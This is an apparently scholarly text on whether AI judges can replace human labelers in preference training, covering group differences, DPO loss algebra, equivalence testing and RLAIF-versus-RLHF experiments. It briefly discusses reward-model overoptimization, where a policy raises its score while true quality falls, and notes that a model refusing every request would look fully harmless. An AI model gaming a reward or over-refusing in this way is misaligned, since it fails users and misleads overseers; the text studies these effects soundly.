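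Suppose 58 percent of younger labelers and 42 percent of older ones choose the longer response in a pair. The tester divides all the labelers by whether they usually favor longer responses on other pairs. In both age groups, the longer response is chosen by 70 percent of those who usually favor longer responses and 30 percent of those who don't. The pair therefore shows no differential functioning, and the gap exists only because more of the younger labelers generally favor longer responses. If the percentages had been 70 and 50 for younger and older labelers with the same general preference, something specific to this pair would have divided the age groups.

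Matching removes any difference that affects all pairs equally, so a judge that favors length everywhere could show no differential functioning. The method is for finding unusual pairs, and the tester needs a separate comparison of overall tendencies. The method also needs many labelers on each pair. An AI judge with a fixed prompt is a single labeler, so the method is better suited to comparing two pools of people.

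Testing every pair creates many false alarms. At the 5 percent level, about 50 of 1,000 pairs would look different by chance. The Educational Testing Service therefore reserves its most serious category for test questions whose difference is both statistically significant and large, meaning that the matched odds differ by a factor of about 1.9 or more. Like a margin, this rule excludes differences that are real but small.

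### Opposite preferences that cancel out

Two groups can have clear and opposite preferences that disappear when a developer pools their labels. Suppose a set of pairs each contains a cautious answer and a blunt one, and the pool consists of two groups:

| | Share of pool | Chance of choosing the cautious answer | Score gap in favor of the cautious answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group | 70% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
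| Smaller group | 30% | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| Whole pool | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The average label probability is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.50. Two people drawn from the pool agree no more often than chance, and a reward model that fits the pooled labels learns that caution makes no difference. An AI judge that flips a coin matches the pooled probability exactly, but its probability differs from the larger group's by 0.15 and from the smaller group's by 0.35. The smaller group has the stronger preference, and two of its members would agree about 75 percent of the time.

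If the developer knows who belongs to which group, a comparison within groups easily reveals the difference. Otherwise the developer needs several labels from each person, because the data look exactly like coin flips if everyone labels just one such pair. If everyone labels 20, a typical member of the larger group chooses the cautious answer 13 times and a typical member of the smaller group 3 times, so a model with two hidden types of labeler could separate the two groups without demographic data.

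Tests on the whole pool of annotators favor judges that agree with the larger group. Omar and colleagues simulated pools of ten people in two groups with different correct answers. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed AltRA-Test when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer random errors than the people did. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

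In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Group membership is one example, and others include the criterion a labeler applied and passing moods or lapses. A reward model without access to this context has to combine preferences across contexts. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others.

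This rule can produce surprising rankings. Suppose 70 percent of labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 30 percent rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 70 percent of the time. Response B beats A 30 percent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 65 percent, so A scores highest. If the developer then adds a response D that everyone ranks just below C, A's average stays at 70 percent but B's rises to about 77 percent. The reward model now scores B highest, although no labeler has changed their mind and 70 percent still prefer A to B.

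The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes 80 percent of users worse off by one point and makes the other 20 percent, the low-income students, better off by ten. The average benefit is then +1.2 points, but 80 percent of the labels favor leaving the information out. If the low-income students gained only one point, the average would be −0.6 and the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

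If hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response, the reward model generally still ranks responses by average benefit. The problem arises when the context raises the benefit of some responses and lowers that of others, as income does here.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is:

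Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is similar in shape to the logistic function. A response that some labelers love and others hate gets a large σ. The share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, rather than from hidden context, is called r².

The method was tested on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was more harmless. The table also shows results for ordinary reward models trained on the same labels. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

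| Labels used for training | r² | Ordinary model prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Ordinary model matches human labels on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the two kinds of labels lowered r², as expected when the sources apply different criteria. However, r² is a descriptive measure, not a test. Even before mixing, it was lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so a low value alone doesn't show that a dataset combines two sources.

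### Predicting a distribution or a jury

A developer with a model that predicts how each kind of person would label a pair must still decide how to combine the predictions. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts individual annotators' labels, and the developer chooses what kinds of people should make up a jury. The system then draws juries with that makeup and combines their predicted labels. This lets the developer set each group's weight explicitly instead of letting it depend on who signed up to label. In the example with cautious and blunt answers, the pool was split evenly, but a jury with equal numbers from each group would lean toward the blunt answer, choosing the cautious one with an average probability of 0.40.

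Comparing whole distributions can also show differences that averages hide. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both groups averaged 0.375. But the men all chose the second or third option, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. A judge that matched the average would not necessarily match either group's distribution, though four people per group are too few to establish that the groups differ.

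### When either response would do

Two people may also give different labels because both think either response is acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most labeling tasks use forced choice, where a labeler must pick one answer. The paper's alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every answer the labeler considers reasonable.

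Suppose people and an AI judge both find only the longer response acceptable in 30 percent of pairs, only the shorter one in 10 percent, and either one in 60 percent. When either is acceptable, people choose at random and the judge chooses the longer one 90 percent of the time. People then choose the longer response in 60 percent of all pairs and the judge in 84 percent, although they have the same opinion of every pair. Conversely, a judge that finds only the longer response acceptable in 60 percent of pairs, and only the shorter one in the other 40 percent, would match the people's overall rate despite having quite different opinions.

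An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates these effects mathematically. It starts with the share of raters who hold each response set, then applies an error matrix like Dawid and Skene's and a second matrix for how raters choose from their sets. The error matrix is the same for all raters, which is a strong simplification. Forced-choice labels alone can't determine all of these quantities, so the tester also needs some response sets.

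In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. How a judge breaks ties still matters for training, however, because the reward model learns only from which response won. When the longer response wins 60 percent of the time in people's labels and 84 percent in the judge's, the reward model will learn a larger preference for length from the judge, even if the judge and the people would accept the same responses.

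### Thirteen groups in DICES-350

Omar and colleagues applied AltRA-Test within demographic groups using DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. These are safety labels, not preferences between two responses. There were 13 groups of 7 to 75 people, and each person belonged to one group each for age, education, gender and race.

With labels from the whole pool, four AI judges passed using their best prompts: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of the 13 groups. The other three narrowly failed in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna also narrowly failed in two others.

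Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposed a misalignment that pooling had averaged out. That may be true, but the test is also harder to pass in some groups than in others. AltRA-Test lets a judge disagree with people up to 15 percent more than they disagree with one another, so the judge must agree more with a group whose members agree more among themselves. The last column below applies that limit to the race groups, for a judge that uses each label about as often as people do.

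| Group | Annotators | Alpha among people | Lowest acceptable alpha between judge and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

A judge could agree equally well with every group and fail the test only in the Latinx group, where people agreed with each other most. In the White group, it would need hardly any agreement beyond chance to pass. Alpha was below the test's recommended minimum of 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, so passing in those groups is weak evidence that a judge represents them.

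A good judge is also less likely to pass in every group as the number of groups grows. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing in each group and the results are independent, it has only a 25 percent chance of passing in all 13, so a failure in one group is unsurprising. However, requiring a pass in every group keeps the chance of accepting a judge that is unacceptable in at least one group at or below 5 percent, without any correction for multiple tests.

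The opposite problem arises when a tester looks for differences and reports any group with a significant one. With 13 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 49 percent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the level by the number of tests, so a group's p-value would have to be below 0.004.

The three judges' failures in the same group are not independent, because all three faced the same conversations and the same 22 people. If those people happened to be unusual, every judge would be affected. Labeling more conversations wouldn't solve this, because the labels would still come from the same 22 people. A developer who wants to know about Latinx users in general needs more Latinx annotators. The developer should also test directly whether a judge's shortfall is larger in that group than in the others, because a pass in one group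 and a narrow failure in another do not establish that the groups differ.

### Telling a judge whom to represent

A developer might try to avoid the problem by telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open-weight models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its predicted distribution of ratings matched a group's. For models trained to follow instructions, describing the annotator as Black lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the description raised the models' ratings by 0.080.

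Adding more demographic attributes to a prompt doesn't reliably improve a model's agreement with people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks. Agreement typically peaked with one to three attributes, and some models did best with none. The paper also cites earlier evidence that individuals often differ more than demographic groups do, which limits how well any group description can predict a person's labels.

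### Gaps caused by the number of annotators

Some apparent differences between groups come from how many people labeled each item. When given no description of the annotator, the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested matched White annotators better than Black ones. The average gap was 0.089 for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. But many items had only one Black or Asian annotator, while other groups often had several.

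A judge can appear more accurate for one group than for another with identical preferences, simply because the groups have different numbers of annotators per pair. Suppose everyone in both groups chooses the first response with probability 0.5, and the judge correctly predicts 0.5. If one group has one annotator per pair, the observed share is always 0 or 1, so the judge appears to be wrong by 0.5 every time. If the other group has four annotators per pair, the judge's average error appears to be only about 0.19.

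To check for this, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen annotation per group for each item and recalculated the gaps, averaging over 20 random selections. The gaps for base models shrank substantially, and a few changed direction. The gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but every one of these models still matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The direction of the racial gap therefore seems real for instruction-tuned models, but its original size was partly an effect of the data.

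The difference between the two kinds of model makes sense because base models spread their predictions across more of the possible ratings. In the two-label example, a judge that always predicts the first response with certainty has an average error of 0.5 regardless of the number of annotators. Only a judge that predicts an intermediate probability has a lower average error with a larger group. Matching the numbers has a drawback, because a single annotation per item contains no information about disagreement within the group.

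The same problem affects a measure in *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), which counts how often a model gives a label that no human annotator chose. In a dataset with about 32 annotators per item, the annotators together used 92 percent of the possible labels on an average item. In three datasets with fewer than six annotators per item, they used between 35 and 58 percent. A model that chose labels at random would therefore give a label that no annotator chose on about 8 percent of items in the first dataset and on 42 to 65 percent in the others.

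## How differences in labels become differences in trained models

Agreement statistics, two-sample tests and equivalence tests all compare labels. The effect of swapping label sources on a trained model also depends on how training responds to changes in label probabilities. For DPO, we can derive that response in a few lines of algebra.

### Label probabilities in the DPO loss

For responses A and B to a prompt x, let u be the policy's scaled log-ratio margin, the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss:

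u = β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)]

The margin is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy makes A more likely relative to B. The loss is −log σ(u) if the labeler prefers A and −log σ(−u) if the labeler prefers B. A source with label probability g prefers A with probability g, so its expected loss is:

−g log σ(u) − (1 − g) log σ(−u)

Since log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u, this simplifies to:

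expected loss = −log σ(−u) − g·u

The label probability appears only in the last term. If another source has label probability h on the same pair, everything else cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. Averaged over all training pairs:

loss with h − loss with g = average of (g − h)·u

Xia and colleagues estimate this difference on pairs that both people and an AI judge have labeled, and use it to correct the loss computed from the judge's other labels.

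If the average of (g − h)·u is zero for every policy that training could reach, both sources give the same loss everywhere and therefore the same best policy, however much their labels differ. If the average is far from zero for some of those policies, one source gives them a much lower loss than the other does. The effect of swapping sources depends on how the label differences align with the margins of reachable policies. The typical size of the differences only limits how large the average can be, because the average cannot exceed the root-mean-square label difference times the root-mean-square margin.

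### Many differences that cancel, and a few that don't

Suppose a policy can change only by becoming more or less inclined to write long answers. Its margin in favor of the longer response is w on every pair, and the loss is lowest when σ(w) equals the share of pairs in which the label source chooses the longer response. People choose it 55 percent of the time, so w is 0.20.

One AI judge's probability of choosing the longer response differs from people's by 0.3 on every pair, higher on half of the pairs and lower on the other half. Another judge's probability matches people's exactly on 90 percent of pairs and is 0.3 higher on the rest. The last column shows the odds of a long answer over a short one after training with β at 0.1, if the two were equally likely before training.

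| Source | Root-mean-square difference from people | Chooses the longer response | w | Odds of the long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0 | 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |
| Judge with scattered differences | 0.30 | 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |
| Judge with a few differences, all about length | 0.09 | 58% | 0.32 | 25 to 1 |

A two-sample test would detect the judge that differs from people on every pair far more easily than the judge that differs on a tenth of them. But the first judge's labels train the same policy as people's labels do, while the second judge's labels train a policy much more inclined to write long answers.

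A real language model can change in so many ways that scattered differences won't cancel perfectly. With enough training it can fit individual pairs, but memorizing one pair helps little on new prompts. Simple features such as length carry over easily. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on pairs of summaries and checked how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability. Length was a much better predictor for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, than for the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. It also predicted better when the policy stayed close to its starting point. A difference in how two sources treat length may therefore matter more for a small model than for a large one.

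The training method may matter too. Razin et al., in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that scores implied by a language model's own probabilities, as in DPO, depend more on superficial features of the wording than a separate reward model's scores do. If two sources differ mainly in which phrases they prefer, DPO could magnify that difference more than training with a separate reward model would.

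### The same label probabilities on a different mix of pairs

Two sources can have the same label probability on every pair and still lead to different trained policies if they differ in how often they label each pair. A policy with a limited number of parameters can produce only some combinations of scores. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO picks the combination whose label probabilities come closest to the source's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

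In one example, a prompt has a best response, a middling one and a poor one, with true scores of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all the labels compare the middling response with the poor one, DPO raises the parameter to fit them. The best response then becomes less likely than before training, even though every label probability is correct. If the data covered all three pairs equally, the same label probabilities would move the policy toward the best response.

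Something similar could happen if human annotators skip pairs they find difficult and an AI judge labels every pair. A fair comparison of two sources therefore needs the same pairs, with the same number of labels on each.

### A labeler that always picks the majority's favorite

In the earlier example, 70 percent of people prefer A. A judge that always picks the pool's favorite agrees with people 70 percent of the time, while people agree with one another 58 percent of the time. But training on the judge's labels has a very different effect from training on people's labels.

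With labels from people, the expected loss is −log σ(−u) − 0.7u, which is lowest at a score gap of u = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With labels from the judge, the loss is −log σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy for such labels never produces B, no matter how strong the KL penalty is. With β at 1 and a reference policy equally likely to write either response, people's labels would lead to a policy that writes A 70% of the time, and the judge's labels to one that writes only A.

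The distortion is greatest on pairs where the choice is close. The slope of the expected loss is σ(u) − g. Training starts with σ(u) at 0.5, so the initial push toward A is g − 0.5.

| People who prefer A | Initial push, people's labels | Initial push, judge's labels | Final score gap, people's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.94 |

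The judge's labels push the policy ten times as strongly as people's labels do when people are split 55 to 45, but only slightly more strongly when people nearly all agree.

Human data can cause a similar problem. When each pair has one label, the observed share is always 0 or 1, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that DPO can overfit such data. But among ten similar pairs that divide people 70 to 30, about three human labels will favor the less popular kind of response, while none of the judge's labels will. A network that learns from the human labels for all ten pairs will settle on a moderate gap.

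No real training run reaches an infinite gap, because developers stop early and often regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. With the judge's labels, the final gap depends on when training stops and how strong the regularization is, not on how divided people were. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that an imperfectly fitted reward model helps keep the policy near its starting point, and that DPO loses this protection.

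This effect is a problem for a developer who wants the model to reflect a range of opinion, though a developer who always wants the most popular answer might welcome it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that language models often give the dominant opinion more than 99 percent probability, and examines reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause.

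The distinction may matter much less for selecting good answers. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of labels. They trained some smaller reward models on labels that always favored the response the large model scored higher, and others on labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6 percent of 300,000 pairs, but the quality of the answers that the smaller models selected grew with the amount of data according to roughly the same formula. The experiment measured only average quality, so it can't show whether the two kinds of labels would also produce equally varied policies.

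### Accurate reward models and poor policies

When a developer trains a reward model separately from the policy, they can train one on each source and compare how accurately the two score test responses. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that the resulting policies will match, because optimizing a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring responses more common, including those whose high scores are mistakes.

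Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers from a policy correctly and scores the other one ten points too high. The average error is only 0.01 points. Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimize against a reward model, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the developer gets an overrated answer 0.1 percent of the time. With n = 1,000, the sample includes at least one overrated answer 63 percent of the time, and the ten extra points will usually give that answer the highest score. A reward model that scored every answer ten points too high would have a much larger average error but do no harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, a constant error leaves the ranking unchanged, so what matters is how errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors.

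Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2024. A low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to achieve that error and still lead to a poor policy. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy can fail even when its reward estimate converges to the true reward as data accumulate. A pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, avoids this failure if the data cover the good responses well enough.

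Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, also doesn't measure how widely the model's scores are spread. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the reward model's scores have low variance across the responses that the policy is likely to write. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of that variance, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value.

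Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model's scores in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixes of response pairs. These models correctly ranked 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but the policy trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models. The table shows how strongly several properties of a reward model correlated with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

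| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Variance of scores on the policy's responses | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from very few reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found that the accuracy of a DPO policy's implied scores had little or no correlation with how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries.

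Two sources that favor the same response in every pair, but with different label probabilities, could produce reward models with equal accuracy but different variance. Policies trained with those reward models would then improve at different rates. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. Two sources that appear interchangeable for one language model might therefore not be interchangeable for another.

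### Overoptimization

A policy can continue to gain reward-model score while its true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. Its labels trained smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimized policies against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these formulas, with a and b fitted separately for each method:

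- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

A larger b means that quality peaks sooner. Suppose a is 1 for two reward models, while b is 0.1 for the one trained on people's labels and 0.2 for the one trained on an AI judge's. The gap between them depends heavily on how hard the developer optimizes:

| Best-of-n sampling | d | Gain, people's labels | Gain, judge's labels |
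| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n ≈ 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| n ≈ 22,000 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

With a margin of 0.2, the sources would look interchangeable in the top row and clearly different in the bottom row. A comparison should therefore include the strongest optimization the developer plans to use.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with seven strengths of KL penalty. When the penalty was weak, policies usually performed best after training on the first quarter of the data and then got worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other patterns that an imperfect reward model can produce, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

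The amount of data affects how far a policy can safely move. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the largest possible gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. A budget much larger than log M adds risk without adding gain. In their experiments, peak quality closely followed the square root of log M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase in data that raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent. An AI judge can supply many more labels than people can for the same money, but extra labels bring slowly growing benefits and don't correct the judge's biases. A test of the sources themselves should use equal numbers of labels from each.

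### Designing a behavioral test

Since no simple property of the labels or the reward model reliably predicts the trained policy, the most direct evidence comes from training on each source and comparing the results.

1. Have both sources label the same pairs, with the same number of labels on each.
2. Train several replicate runs on each source's labels, with the same settings and different random seeds.
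3. List the behaviors of interest and set a margin for each one before looking at any results.
4. Measure every behavior in every run on new prompts.
5. Compare the difference between sources with the variation between runs of the same source.

If possible, each run should also use a fresh draw of labels, since labels from a different group of annotators in the same pool might produce a slightly different model. Neither source should supply the measurements, because an AI judge that supplied the training labels would tend to favor models trained on them. If the developer also wants to know whether a particular trait of a judge caused a difference, it is better to compare two judges that differ only in that trait than to compare a judge with a group of people.

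The margins should reflect how much harm a change would do. A developer might accept answers that are 10 percent longer, but a rise of no more than a tenth of a percentage point in how often the model gives instructions for making weapons. If training is unstable, a margin based on the variation between seeds would be so large that almost any source could pass. Such a margin only ensures that a swap changes the model no more than a rerun does.

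### How many prompts and runs

Suppose two models each give a false answer to 5 percent of prompts, and the developer wants to show that their rates differ by less than one percentage point. If p is the rate and m is the margin, the number of prompts per model for 90 percent power is:

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

One 1.645 is the threshold for each of the two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. The other limits the chance of failing each test to 5 percent when the true rates are equal, which leaves a 90 percent chance of passing both. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.01, the comparison needs about 10,300 prompts per model. Halving the margin quadruples this number. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

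This calculation compares two particular models and ignores run-to-run variation. Suppose the false-answer rate also varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the model from each run answers 10,300 prompts. The table shows the half-width of the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between sources.

| Runs per source | Standard error, points | Interval extends by, points |
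| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

With two runs per source, the interval can't fit inside a margin of one point even if the observed difference is zero. More prompts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the interval's half-width from 1.59 points to 1.46. With three runs per source, the interval could fit only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero. Restoring 90 percent power takes about eight runs per source.

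These intervals describe the average model from each source, but a developer usually releases a single model. If runs vary more with one source, a bad model is more likely from that source even when the averages match. The developer should therefore also compare the spread of the runs, although eight runs per source give only a rough estimate.

### Many behaviors at once

Checking many behaviors for differences produces false alarms, just as checking many groups of people does. The Holm correction, which Aouad and colleagues used to compare scaling formulas, gives the same protection against false alarms as the Bonferroni correction and never detects fewer differences. With 20 behaviors, the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

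Showing equivalence on all 20 behaviors requires no correction for multiple testing, but each test needs more power. For two identical sources to have a 90 percent chance of passing 20 independent tests, each test needs about 99.5 percent power. In the false-answer example, that requires about 18,700 prompts per model, again without accounting for run-to-run variation. A developer who reports only the behaviors that passed needs a correction, because some may have passed by chance.

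No list will include every behavior that might change, so a tester can look for unexpected differences by comparing whole collections of responses. For example, the tester can train a classifier to predict, from a response, which source's labels were used to train the model that wrote it. The tester has to evaluate the classifier on responses from model training runs that were not in its training data, because otherwise it could succeed by recognizing the quirks of individual runs.

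The p-value should come from shuffling whole runs between the sources, not single responses, and this sets a minimum number of runs. With three runs per source, the six runs can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 for a statistic that treats the sources symmetrically. Four runs per source allow 35 splits, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03. If the classifier finds a difference, the tester can read the responses it identifies most confidently, work out what has changed, and measure that behavior against a margin in new runs.

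## Training experiments that compare human and AI labels

Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels. It compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies and writing harmless replies.

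The researchers started with pairs that people had already labeled, about 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of reply. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model from 2023, labeled the same pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two probabilities. An AI label could therefore be a value such as 0.6, which avoids the unlimited score gaps that arise when a judge's labels are always 0 or 1.

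They then trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy from the same smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. For summaries, however, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 XS, because each was more accurate that way.

Human raters ranked the responses from both policies and from a baseline, the same small model before reinforcement learning. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, so the researchers also estimated the results for responses of equal length.

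| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-label policy beats baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-label policy beats baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-label policy beats human-label policy | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmlessness, raters marked each response as harmful or harmless. They rated 64 percent of the baseline's responses harmless, 76 percent of the human-label policy's and 88 percent of the AI-label policy's.

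### What "equally preferred" supports

Lee and colleagues call the two policies equally preferred on the first two tasks because neither head-to-head result differs significantly from 50 percent. The April 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cites the experiment as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback. But Lee and colleagues set no margin beforehand and did not test for equivalence.

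With 1,000 independent comparisons, a result of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 53 percent. The actual number was probably smaller, because the researchers collected about 2,000 items, with three ratings each, for all their experiments together. If they had declared a margin of five points, 1,000 comparisons would have been enough to show equivalence for summaries, with a 90 percent interval of 47.4 to 52.6 percent. The equal-length estimate of 47 percent would not have shown equivalence, because its interval of 44.4 to 49.6 percent extends below 45 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the longer summaries were really better.

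These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, since the comparison uses one final policy from each source. Another experiment suggests that this could matter. PaLM 2 L labeled the summary pairs with two prompts, and its labels matched human ones 76.1 percent of the time with a basic prompt and 78.0 percent with a detailed one that asked for reasoning. Raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time, a larger gap than the one between the AI-label and human-label policies. Without replicate runs, we can't tell how much of the gap between the two prompts' policies came from the labels.

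Agreement with people predicted the trained policy's quality poorly in other comparisons too. The detailed prompt led to a better policy but a less accurate reward model (74.2 percent against 77.9 percent on held-out human labels). Replacing the large labeler with the small PaLM 2 XS lowered agreement with people from 78.0 to 62.7 percent, but the resulting policy's win rate against the baseline fell only from 71 to 68 percent.

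The two sources were clearly not interchangeable on harmlessness. The policy trained on AI labels led by a statistically significant 12 points, so AI labels would pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test with any margin below 12 points. This lead may not mean the AI labels are better, since a model that refused every request would be 100 percent harmless. A developer would also need to know how often each policy refused reasonable requests.

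### Behaviors that a win rate can hide

Two policies can tie overall if each is better at something different. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that the human-label policy sometimes made up details, such as an age of 20 for someone whose post gave no age, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Raters' scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence on 70 examples showed no significant difference, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial one. The summaries were similar in length, averaging 164 characters for the AI-label policy and 161 for the human-label policy.

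A model can win more comparisons while giving fewer acceptable answers. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's labels for 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. The researchers checked ChatGPT's labels against human judgments on 500 pairs from each main category, excluding ties, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Prompts | ChatGPT's accuracy | Accuracy with answer checking |
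| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Math | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% |

The average over all prompts was 59 percent, but ChatGPT was useful on open questions and no better than chance on multiple choice. According to Li and colleagues, it tended to reward detail and style even when the answer was wrong. To correct this on math and multiple-choice questions, they gave ChatGPT the correct answer. A response with the right answer then beats one with a wrong answer, two wrong responses tie, and ChatGPT compares the reasoning only when both are right.

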